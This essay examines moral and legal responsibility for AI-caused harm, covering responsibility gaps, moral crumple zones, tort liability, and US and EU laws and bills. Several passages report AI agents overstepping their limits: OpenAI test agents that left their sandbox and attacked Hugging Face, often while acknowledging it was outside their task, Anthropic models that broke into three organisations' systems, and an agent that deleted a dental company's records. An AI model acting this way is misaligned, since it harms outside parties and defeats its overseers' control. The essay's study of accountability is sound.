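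The third premise is the most open to dispute. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells will miss, and we hold her responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks artillery is a good comparison for a weapon that is merely unreliable, but not for one that makes decisions. He instead compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who makes decisions that commanders don't fully control but is too young to be held responsible for them.

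The comparison with child soldiers could also support the opposite conclusion. Most people would blame a commander who sends children into battle more than one who sends adults, because children can't be held responsible for what they do. Sparrow could reply that the commander is to blame for sending the children, not for each killing. That distinction matters in a trial, where recklessness and murder are different charges, but the commander is still to blame either way.

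Sparrow grants that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement eventually, because people react too slowly and an enemy can jam the radio link. Even while the requirement lasts, it may not help much. A fighter pilot who attacks a target because an AI system has marked it as hostile depends on a judgement she can't check in time. The engineer at the dental company was in a similar position, since his screen didn't show whether a backup existed.

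### Whether there is a gap at all

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that new technology doesn't create gaps in responsibility, because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate it. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises part of Tigard's case as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target of blame, then there was never anyone to blame and demanding a culprit is a mistake, just as we don't speak of a responsibility gap when lightning strikes a house.

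This seems right about some demands for a culprit, but lightning is a poor comparison for a machine that a company built, sold and profited from. People who lose a relative to such a machine aren't confused to expect an explanation and amends from someone. Tigard may be correct that no blame is missing, but the families would still have nobody to ask for either.

*Find the Gap* gives a different reason for doubting that machines have created a new problem. People constantly act with incomplete knowledge and control, and we still hold one another responsible. If every shortfall in either removed responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. The paper defends holding people responsible partly because doing so helps them become more responsible. A surgeon who has to explain a death she could barely have foreseen may prepare better for the next operation. This is a good reason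 to ask for explanations, but a weaker reason to punish someone who wasn't at fault.

Some of the disagreement comes from using "responsibility" for different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A car crash that nobody involved could have predicted or prevented alone |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain a decision to the people it affects | A doctor can't tell a patient why an AI system reached its diagnosis |
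| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A contractor can't or won't explain errors in a state's welfare software |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able to fulfil it | A manager sincerely believes that her product's side effects are not her concern |

Distinguishing these gaps helps because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Software that explains a diagnosis would help the doctor talk to her patient, but it wouldn't show who was at fault if the diagnosis was wrong. An insurer can compensate a victim without anyone deserving blame. Matthias and Sparrow were mostly concerned with culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the two were pessimistic partly because they looked at one gap and one cause, when large bureaucracies created similar gaps long before machines could learn.

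One proposal is to design the whole system, including its users and managers, for "meaningful human control", meaning that it should respond to the relevant human reasons and fit the abilities of the people in charge. This is a sensible aim, but the proposal only outlines how it would address each gap in responsibility.

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He starts from tragic choices, in which every option breaks a moral obligation. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them, and she may feel guilty for years. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, passing the decision to someone else, or deciding and living with the consequences. Danaher thinks that delegating the choice to a machine can remove some of the psychological and moral burden, but only if we accept that nobody is fully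 responsible for the result.

He limits the claim to some choices and admits that some autonomous systems make the burden heavier. Someone still has to decide how the machine should choose between patients, and that person makes the tragic choice in advance for thousands of people. Relieving the doctor of the choice may also leave a family with no person to explain why their father didn't get the ventilator. The argument doesn't apply to most of the accidents in earlier sections, because they didn't involve tragic choices. For example, backing up the dental records would not have broken any obligation.

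### The problem of many hands

Blame can be hard to place even when every machine is simple and predictable. Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. Each person may do or know too little to deserve blame for the whole outcome.

Small risks that seem acceptable separately can add up. Suppose 20 teams work on an AI system, and each takes a shortcut that adds a 0.5% chance of a serious accident. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. Each team can reasonably say that its own shortcut hardly mattered, yet the company would probably have refused a 10% risk if anyone had asked it to approve one.

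In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed the difficulty of assigning blame among many contributors as one of four barriers to accountability in computing, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*. The others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. The Therac-25 was a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured several patients in the 1980s. No single programmer's error explains why hospitals kept using it. Kroll and colleagues attribute the failure to act on early incidents to overconfidence in the machine's design and to poor risk assessment by operators and regulators.

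Thompson doesn't think that many hands excuse everyone. Besides ignorance, he examines two common excuses:

- **"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have."** This fails for the same reason as a funder's claim that the developer would have found the money elsewhere.
- **"I had no choice."** Officials usually mean that they disliked all their options. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on more spending on safety.

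He also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. Perhaps nobody is responsible for an entire oil spill, even though a particular manager is responsible for skipping the usual precautions at the well. In the dental case, the release manager isn't to blame for the loss of six years of records, but she may be to blame for approving an agent that testers had tried only on files nobody needed.

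Even so, Thompson thinks that the individual shares of blame, added together, often seem too small for a disaster. Perhaps we should not expect the total to match the scale of the disaster. A brief lapse can cause enormous harm, so the size of the harm is a poor measure of how badly anyone behaved.

### Three proposed answers

One answer is to blame the organisation, which usually has more money than its employees and more power to change how it works. Philosophers have argued about whether an organisation can be a moral agent, but Thompson points out that we can fine or condemn one without settling this. He objects to blaming only the organisation, because that treats the person who ignored a warning the same as the person who gave it, and so gives employees less reason to be careful.

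Official inquiries also have to decide whether to blame individuals. The 9/11 Commission deliberately avoided doing so, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks this made its report less useful to later decision-makers. Investigators who use blame-free methods such as CAST would disagree. One compromise is to identify each decision and the position of the person who made it, and leave judgement to others. OpenAI's report does this for only some decisions.

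Another answer is to assign responsibility in advance. Thompson would appoint people to watch for faults in how an organisation works and to correct them or recommend corrections. If these overseers neglect this duty, we know whom to blame for the neglect, even when many others contributed to the disaster. In the example of the 20 teams, somebody would have the job of adding up the risks.

Overseers need both independence and detailed knowledge, and Thompson admits that these conflict. People learn how an organisation really works partly from friends inside it, and friendship makes criticism harder. Overseers also need the power to act, because someone who has to answer for a release she can't stop is little more than a convenient person to blame.

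A third possibility is that someone takes responsibility without being at fault. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens reply to Sparrow that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. Sparrow worried that it would be unfair to punish an officer for a machine's choice, but it is less unfair if the officer has consented. A general asked to accept this responsibility would also have a strong reason to find out how reliable the weapon is before agreeing.

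But a promise to accept blame doesn't make someone guilty, and a company could pay a person to take the blame. Thompson notes that officials already "take responsibility" for failures without suffering consequences. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes instead that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies each take on part of the responsibility. This is fairer because each would answer for something it can control, but it could recreate the problem of many hands unless everyone knows exactly which part is theirs.

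### The moral crumple zone

When blame is hard to place, it often falls on whoever was nearest to the machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) explains that a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the automated system.

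Elish's main aviation case is Air France flight 447. In 2009 it was crossing the Atlantic on autopilot when ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand. One of them kept pulling the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

The pilots made serious mistakes, and many accounts of the crash focused on those mistakes. Elish points out that automation had changed the pilots' work. Pilots of such aircraft rarely flew by hand at high altitude, so they had little practice, and the autopilot handed them control when it could no longer function. An airline that blames only the pilots may replace or retrain them and leave the next crew in much the same position.

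The idea is easy to overuse, since someone near the machine may also deserve blame. The safety driver in Tempe had a poorly designed job, but an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The idea better fits the engineer at the dental company, who had a few seconds to react and calls to answer. If a careful person in the same job could have done very little to prevent the harm, the blame belongs mostly with whoever designed the job.

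Kroll and colleagues see a similar shift in AI safety generally. Developers add monitoring tools or explanations and expect front-line staff or customers to catch the dangers. For example, a warning that a chatbot can make mistakes is useful to people who can check its answers, but it mainly transfers blame to those who can't.

### How people assign blame in experiments

Awad and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame between drivers and automated cars. Participants read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, one driving and the other able to step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

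This is what we would expect if human operators act as moral crumple zones. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too mildly to faults in automated cars, and that leaving safety standards to juries could be a mistake. But their participants knew exactly who had made which mistake. After a real crash, the manufacturer often holds the data that would show who was at fault, so a jury might treat the machine even more leniently, or might distrust the manufacturer and judge the machine more harshly.

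Other research suggests that people readily blame machines when no human shares the controls. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* presented Sparrow's story of the bombed soldiers to participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. They were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. Philosophers who think a machine can't deserve blame would call this a mistake, one that could benefit the people who order or build such weapons.

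The two results are compatible because the studies used very different stories. The shared car had a human driver who was an obvious person to blame, whereas the weapon in Sparrow's story makes the decision itself and has reasons for it. How people assign blame may therefore depend heavily on how a journalist or company describes an accident, especially on whether they present the AI as a tool or as something that decides.

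### Saying that "the AI did it"

Singhal argues that describing a model as having "gone rogue" hides the people behind it. A model's judgement comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles. Others set the thresholds that determine its safeguards. Singhal compares the model to the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a speed bump, which keeps slowing cars after the engineer who ordered it has gone home. On this view, blaming the model reverses the moral crumple zone, because the machine takes the blame instead of the people who shaped it.

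Safety rules can encourage people to overlook some of those who contributed to an incident. Singhal's example is a California law under which a model deceiving its developer in certain ways counts as a critical safety incident. The definition excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, but otherwise doesn't mention whoever instructed the model or connected it to other systems. Singhal wants incident reports to record who made the relevant decisions, as well as what the model did.

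That is good advice, but part of the argument goes too far. Singhal treats going rogue as crossing a line that people happened to draw, so the same behaviour could be rogue under one policy and permitted under another. But breaking into Hugging Face would have been wrong whatever OpenAI's policy allowed. Singhal also accepts that training can produce behaviour no contributor anticipated. The millions of people whose writing ended up in the training data had neither control nor knowledge, so tracing a model's judgement back to them partly explains where that judgement came from but doesn't make them blameworthy.

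Some philosophers would hold AI systems themselves responsible. Danaher describes a proposal by Christian List to treat some AI systems like group agents, such as companies, which we already hold responsible. But a company has money to pay a fine and directors who can change its conduct, and a model has neither. Retraining a model after an accident is closer to repair than to punishment, and the developer still has to decide to do it. California has already barred companies from using the defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

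Leaving the AI out would be just as misleading. If OpenAI had reported only that its staff failed to isolate a test, readers would not have learned that hundreds of agents joined an attack nobody had asked for, often while acknowledging that it was outside their task. Designers need this information to correct the training, and other companies need it to protect their own systems.

"The AI did it" is a reasonable description of what happened, but usually a bad explanation of who is responsible. If the engineer at the dental company writes in his log that the agent deleted the folder, he records a fact that investigators will need. If the operations manager tells the clinic only that, she leaves out the permission she gave and her decision to pause the backups.

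## How the law divides liability

If the operations manager tells the dental clinic that the AI did it, the clinic can still sue. It has to show that a legal rule makes someone pay, but not that anyone deserves moral blame. Most of these rules belong to tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm even from someone they have no contract with. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so the details vary by state.

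### What a victim has to prove

| Rule | Whom the victim sues | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who owed the victim a duty of care | That person or company was careless, and the carelessness caused the harm |
| Strict product liability | The maker or seller of a product | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Whoever carried out the activity, such as blasting | The activity was abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the harm |
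| Vicarious liability | An employer | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job |

Negligence would be easy to show against the dental software company, because the operations manager had heard a warning about the backups. It would be much harder to show against the agent's developer. The clinic would need to know how the designers assigned rewards and what the testers found, and only the developer has those records. A court could order the developer to hand them over, but the clinic would then have to pay experts to interpret them.

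Strict product liability avoids part of this problem because a careful company still pays if its product was defective. The defect may lie in how one item was made, in the design, or in missing warnings. An AI model's defect is usually in its design. Many US courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer at an acceptable cost. That is close to asking whether the designers were careless, so the rule can be less strict than its name suggests. It is also unclear whether a model counts as a product. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter AI rules, complains that the largest developers take advantage of this uncertainty.

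Many US courts also don't let a victim recover financial losses through product liability or negligence unless someone was hurt or property other than the product itself was damaged. Judges could disagree about whether six years of deleted records count as damaged property. The clinic's contract with the software company may therefore be more useful to it than tort law.

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by a person, so an employer isn't automatically liable for an AI agent as it would be for an employee. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal therefore didn't need to treat the chatbot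 as the airline's agent. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Courts need a way to decide what reasonable care requires. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge unattended before it broke loose and sank. He proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Most precautions only reduce the chance of harm, so in its useful form, the Hand test requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents.

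Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing a $200 million loss, so the expected loss is $4 million. The developer could reduce the chance to 0.5% by spending $2 million on better training. The operator could reduce it from 2% to 1% by spending $0.5 million on narrower permissions. If they both act, the chance falls to 0.25%.

| Who takes the precaution | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total |
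|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2% | $4m | $0 | $4m |
| Developer only | 0.5% | $1m | $2m | $3m |
| Operator only | 1% | $2m | $0.5m | $2.5m |
| Both | 0.25% | $0.5m | $2.5m | $3m |

Each precaution is worth taking if the other company does nothing. The developer's costs $2 million and saves $3 million, and the operator's costs $0.5 million and saves $2 million. But once the operator has acted, the developer's precaution saves only $1.5 million. A court that tried the two companies separately, and assumed each time that the other had done nothing, would find that both had a duty to take their precautions. If both companies followed those rulings, the developer's precaution would cost $0.5 million more than it saved.

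Whether the developer's precaution was worth its cost therefore depends on how likely the operator was to leave the permissions broad. If the chance was more than one in three, the precaution was worth it. The number of customers matters even more. Better training protects everyone who uses the model, so with two operators, both already careful, the same $2 million would save $3 million. Large developers have thousands of customers, so the case for spending the money is usually much stronger than in the example, for any fault that training can correct.

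In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested placing the cost of accidents on the cheapest avoider, the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost. In the example, this is the operator, because each dollar it spends prevents $4 of expected loss, while each dollar the developer spends prevents $1.50. With ten operators, a dollar from the developer would prevent $15, so the developer would be the cheapest avoider. For a missing backup, it is nearly always the operator, because the developer can't know the backup is missing.

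The Hand test's weakness is that someone has to estimate the probability of the loss. If that probability were 1% instead of 2%, the developer's precaution would save only $1.5 million even if the operator did nothing, and omitting it would not be negligent. Two honest experts could easily disagree by that much about an agent that has never caused such a loss. In practice, courts rarely do the calculation and instead look at what similar companies do, what warnings people had, and how much trouble the precaution would have been.

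### Dividing the bill

Under comparative fault, the rule in most US states, a jury assigns each party at fault a percentage of the fault. Suppose a victim loses $10 million, and the jury puts 60% of the fault on an operator, 30% on a developer and 10% on the victim. The victim's share reduces the award to $9 million.

How much the victim can collect depends on the state. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so if the operator is bankrupt, the victim gets only the developer's $3 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all $9 million from the developer, which then has to try to recover $6 million from the operator. This moves the risk that one defendant can't pay from the victim to the defendant that can.

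The Institute for Law & AI has recommended that Congress adopt joint and several liability for harms involving AI systems. This would help victims of small operators and give developers a reason to check who their customers are, but it would be hard on a developer that was only slightly at fault. It would also make the exact percentages of fault less important to the victim, which may be an advantage, since juries get little guidance on how to set them.

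### How courts have divided fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

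According to Claims Journal (2026), a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025 that Tesla was 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and McGee 67%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, but the jury could still assign him a share. The jury put the losses at about $129 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

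Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. The division of fault was fairly favourable to the company, and without punitive damages it would have paid $42.6 million, about $17 million less than the offer. The punitive damages made the verdict cost more than settling would have.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups urged the appeals court to overturn it. They object to the size of the punitive damages and to what they see as a new duty to install safety features that aren't standard in the industry. If the court accepts the second objection, a developer could defend itself by showing that its rivals were no more careful.

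Unlike the prosecutors after the Tempe crash, the Florida jury considered the driver and the company together. It found that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive.

Lawsuits over chatbots have not gone as far. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 the court let her product liability claim go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the decision as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so later plaintiffs can cite a preliminary ruling from the case but no finding of liability.

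The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. They also allege that the company cut short safety testing of GPT-4o to launch it before a Google product, so a jury could have to judge OpenAI's decision about how quickly to release the model. In November OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said that Raine had broken its terms of use. Seven more suits against the company began the same month. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog written mainly for lawyers who defend manufacturers, noted in December that no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot litigation.

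Causation is likely to be the hardest issue in these cases. A user in crisis has usually had other troubles, so it is hard for a jury to decide whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, as the but-for test requires.

A German court ruled in June 2026 that Google is liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court held that the summaries are Google's own words and, as Schneier quotes it, "above all an expression of Google's business activities". In ordinary search, by contrast, a company mostly points to what other people have written.

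Schneier calculates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. That estimate is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary. Most of the errors also harm nobody, but the ruling makes Google liable for those that do, and only Google can reduce the error rate. If a warning to check the answer had been enough to avoid liability, the harm would have been left with readers or with the people falsely accused, who may never see the summary.

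### Computer crime and the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents did things at Hugging Face that would be crimes if a person did them on purpose. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Victims can also sue under it, but only if someone has violated it. An agent can't stand trial, and OpenAI's staff had meant to keep the agents inside a sandbox.

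Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from a US law firm, distinguishes three situations:

- A user tells an agent to hack someone. The agent is a tool, and the user's own intent is enough.
- A user gives vague instructions to an agent known to be good at hacking, and it breaks in somewhere. A court would ask whether this was so foreseeable that the user knowingly took part.
- An agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated. Intent is then very hard to prove, unless people had ignored warnings or switched off safety controls.

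The Hugging Face intrusion falls somewhere between the last two. Nobody asked for it, but OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and had seen agents moving through its own network. Prosecutors can sometimes prove wilful blindness instead of knowledge, which means showing that someone believed a fact was very likely true and deliberately avoided finding out. Nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack on an outside company and avoided finding out more. Failing to think of such an attack is carelessness, which isn't enough to prove wilful blindness.

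Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see another route to liability in the part of the CFAA that covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They argue that testing a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet could count as reckless. But the access must still be intentional, because recklessness is enough only for the damage.

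Their two precedents don't quite close this gap. Robert Morris was convicted after his self-copying program spread through university and military computers in 1988 and did more harm than he planned. In 2021, a court allowed a claim that Porsche had damaged a car's system with a remote update. Morris and Porsche both deliberately sent code to other people's computers and were wrong only about its effects, whereas OpenAI's staff didn't mean to send anything to Hugging Face.

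A civil case between Amazon and Perplexity is closer to OpenAI's in one respect, because it concerns an AI agent. Perplexity's browser shopped on Amazon using customers' passwords, and Amazon says this continued after it had withdrawn permission. A court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered Perplexity to stop, though the order is on hold during an appeal. Perplexity knew its agent was using Amazon's site and had received an objection, whereas OpenAI learned which company its agents had attacked only after the attack was over.

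British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent to gain unauthorised access. It asks whether releasing a dangerous system negligently or recklessly should be an offence in itself.

Negligence is the more likely claim because Hugging Face wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to break in. It would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a loss. The July restart is the best evidence on both points, since staff had already received repeated warnings and a pause of a few days would probably have been a small burden compared with the risk.

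The claim would still face difficulties. OpenAI could argue that an attack on an outside company wasn't foreseeable, although a jury that heard about the forbidden internet access in May might disagree. It could also argue that Hugging Face's weak internal barriers contributed, which would reduce the award. The larger obstacle is the rule on purely financial loss. Hugging Face probably spent mostly on investigation and repair, and courts in many states might not let it recover those costs.

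Anyone who makes a similar mistake later will find it harder to deny that the harm was foreseeable. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, after an error left the test environments connected to the internet. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they approved any test with reduced safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be a good defence. If the analysis was poor, the record would help the other side.

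At a Senate hearing in September, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested using existing tools that don't depend on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, including state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair business practices, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weil, another law professor, warned that agents could do what would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That is plausible if the company took reasonable care, since neither criminal law nor negligence law would then apply.

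### The law in California and Europe

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, for example that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was more at fault. The law doesn't create a new ground for suing anyone.

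The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the victim may need to show only that it is likely, unless the company proves otherwise. When several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it.

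Neither the dental clinic nor Hugging Face could claim under the directive, which is open only to individuals and doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. A patient injured because the dentist no longer had her records might have a claim.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. For example, courts could have presumed that a company's breach of certain duties caused what the AI system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on negligence still depend on each member state's law.

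The EU's AI Act regulates companies' conduct and gives victims no right to compensation. It divides duties between "providers", who are mostly developers, and "deployers", the operators. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise it and monitor how it performs. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Several of the dates have changed, and in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most of the duties for high-risk systems:

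| Date | What begins to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 9 December 2026 | The revised Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as lifts |

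Under the revised directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A victim can therefore win more easily if the product fails to meet such a requirement in the AI Act.

### Bills in the US Congress

The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. That argument works only if the existing law really does make them liable, and several members of Congress doubt it:

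| Proposal | Who could be liable | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | Developers, and some deployers | A federal right to sue over defective AI systems |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (autumn 2026) | Developers and operators | Civil and criminal liability when agents hack |
| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Developers | Liability for harm even if the developer took reasonable care |
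| Senator Blackburn's draft (2026) | Developers and deployers | Claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties against developers |

The proposed AI LEAD Act would allow four kinds of claim against a developer, which Drug & Device Law lists as negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and an unreasonably dangerous defect. Deployers would be liable if they modified or misused a system. Otherwise, they could ask the court to dismiss them from the case, provided the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This would protect a small business that used a faulty model as intended, but the victim could still sue that business if the developer had gone bankrupt.

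Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would make an operator liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. It would make a developer liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, and it was testing the agents' hacking skill, so the only open question under the bill would be whether its safeguards were reasonable. Courts are usually reluctant to send people to prison for what they should have known, which is a much bigger step than making a company pay.

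Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue. Third parties such as Hugging Face have no contract with the developer and never chose to use its model.

Other drafts could take rights away. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. An earlier House draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tort law is mostly state law, so a broadly worded override could weaken the lawsuits that the White House says it relies on. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that any federal AI law include a clause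 preserving state tort claims.

Any bill that hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again.

### Contracts, insurance and losses nobody can pay

Companies often agree in advance who will pay if something goes wrong. A contract may cap what a developer owes a customer, or include an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover the other's legal costs and damages. Suppose the dental software company pays the agent's developer $60,000 a year, and their contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the clinic wins $900,000 from the software company, the software company can recover at most $60,000 from the developer, even if a court would have put most of the fault on the developer.

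Such a contract doesn't bind the clinic, which never signed it and can still try to sue the developer directly. But it changes who has a reason to be careful. The Future of Life Institute says that developers use these terms to push liability onto smaller companies that can hardly test or fix the model. For a large bank with its own engineers, the same clause may be a fair exchange for a lower price. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* treats certain liability limits as unconscionable, and the EU's revised directive stops companies from using contracts to avoid liability to injured consumers.

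Insurance can spread a loss, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. An operator may therefore learn only after an accident that its general liability policy does not cover its agent's mistakes. Insurers are understandably worried that a fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders in one week. Car crashes, by contrast, are mostly independent of each other, so an insurer can predict next year's total.

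Some losses would be too large for either an insurer or the company responsible to cover. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in harm. Spending $50 million to halve that risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million. But the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $5 million. Liability therefore gives it very little reason to take the precaution, however strict the rule is.

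One remedy is to require developers to carry insurance or show that they could pay damages. Another, suggested by Weil, is to let juries add punitive damages when a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the larger risk it took while it still has the money. But the court would have to estimate how close the accident came to being a catastrophe, which is even harder than estimating an ordinary probability for the Hand test.

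### Who should be liable

One argument for holding developers strictly liable is that victims can't prove carelessness in a laboratory they can't see into, and only the developer can change the training. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and make developers pay for catastrophic harm regardless of care. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to consider whether a dangerous test is worth running at all, a decision that courts seldom examine. Under negligence, a developer that runs such a test carefully owes nothing if it causes harm.

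One objection to strict liability for developers is that a developer has no control over what an operator does with its model. PocketOS kept a powerful token where its agent could read it, and the developer could not have changed that by spending more on training. If the developer always paid, operators would have less reason to restrict permissions or keep backups. Developers might refuse small customers, or stop publishing model weights because they can't supervise copies. Strict liability would also still require proof of causation.

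Many supporters of strict liability want it only for the worst harms. In a statement to the Senate, Arnold recommended it for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm proposed it for serious injury or death linked to an AI cyber incident, and would apply it to deployers as well as developers. The Future of Life Institute suggested a graded scheme, with strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems and a rebuttable presumption of developer negligence for less capable ones.

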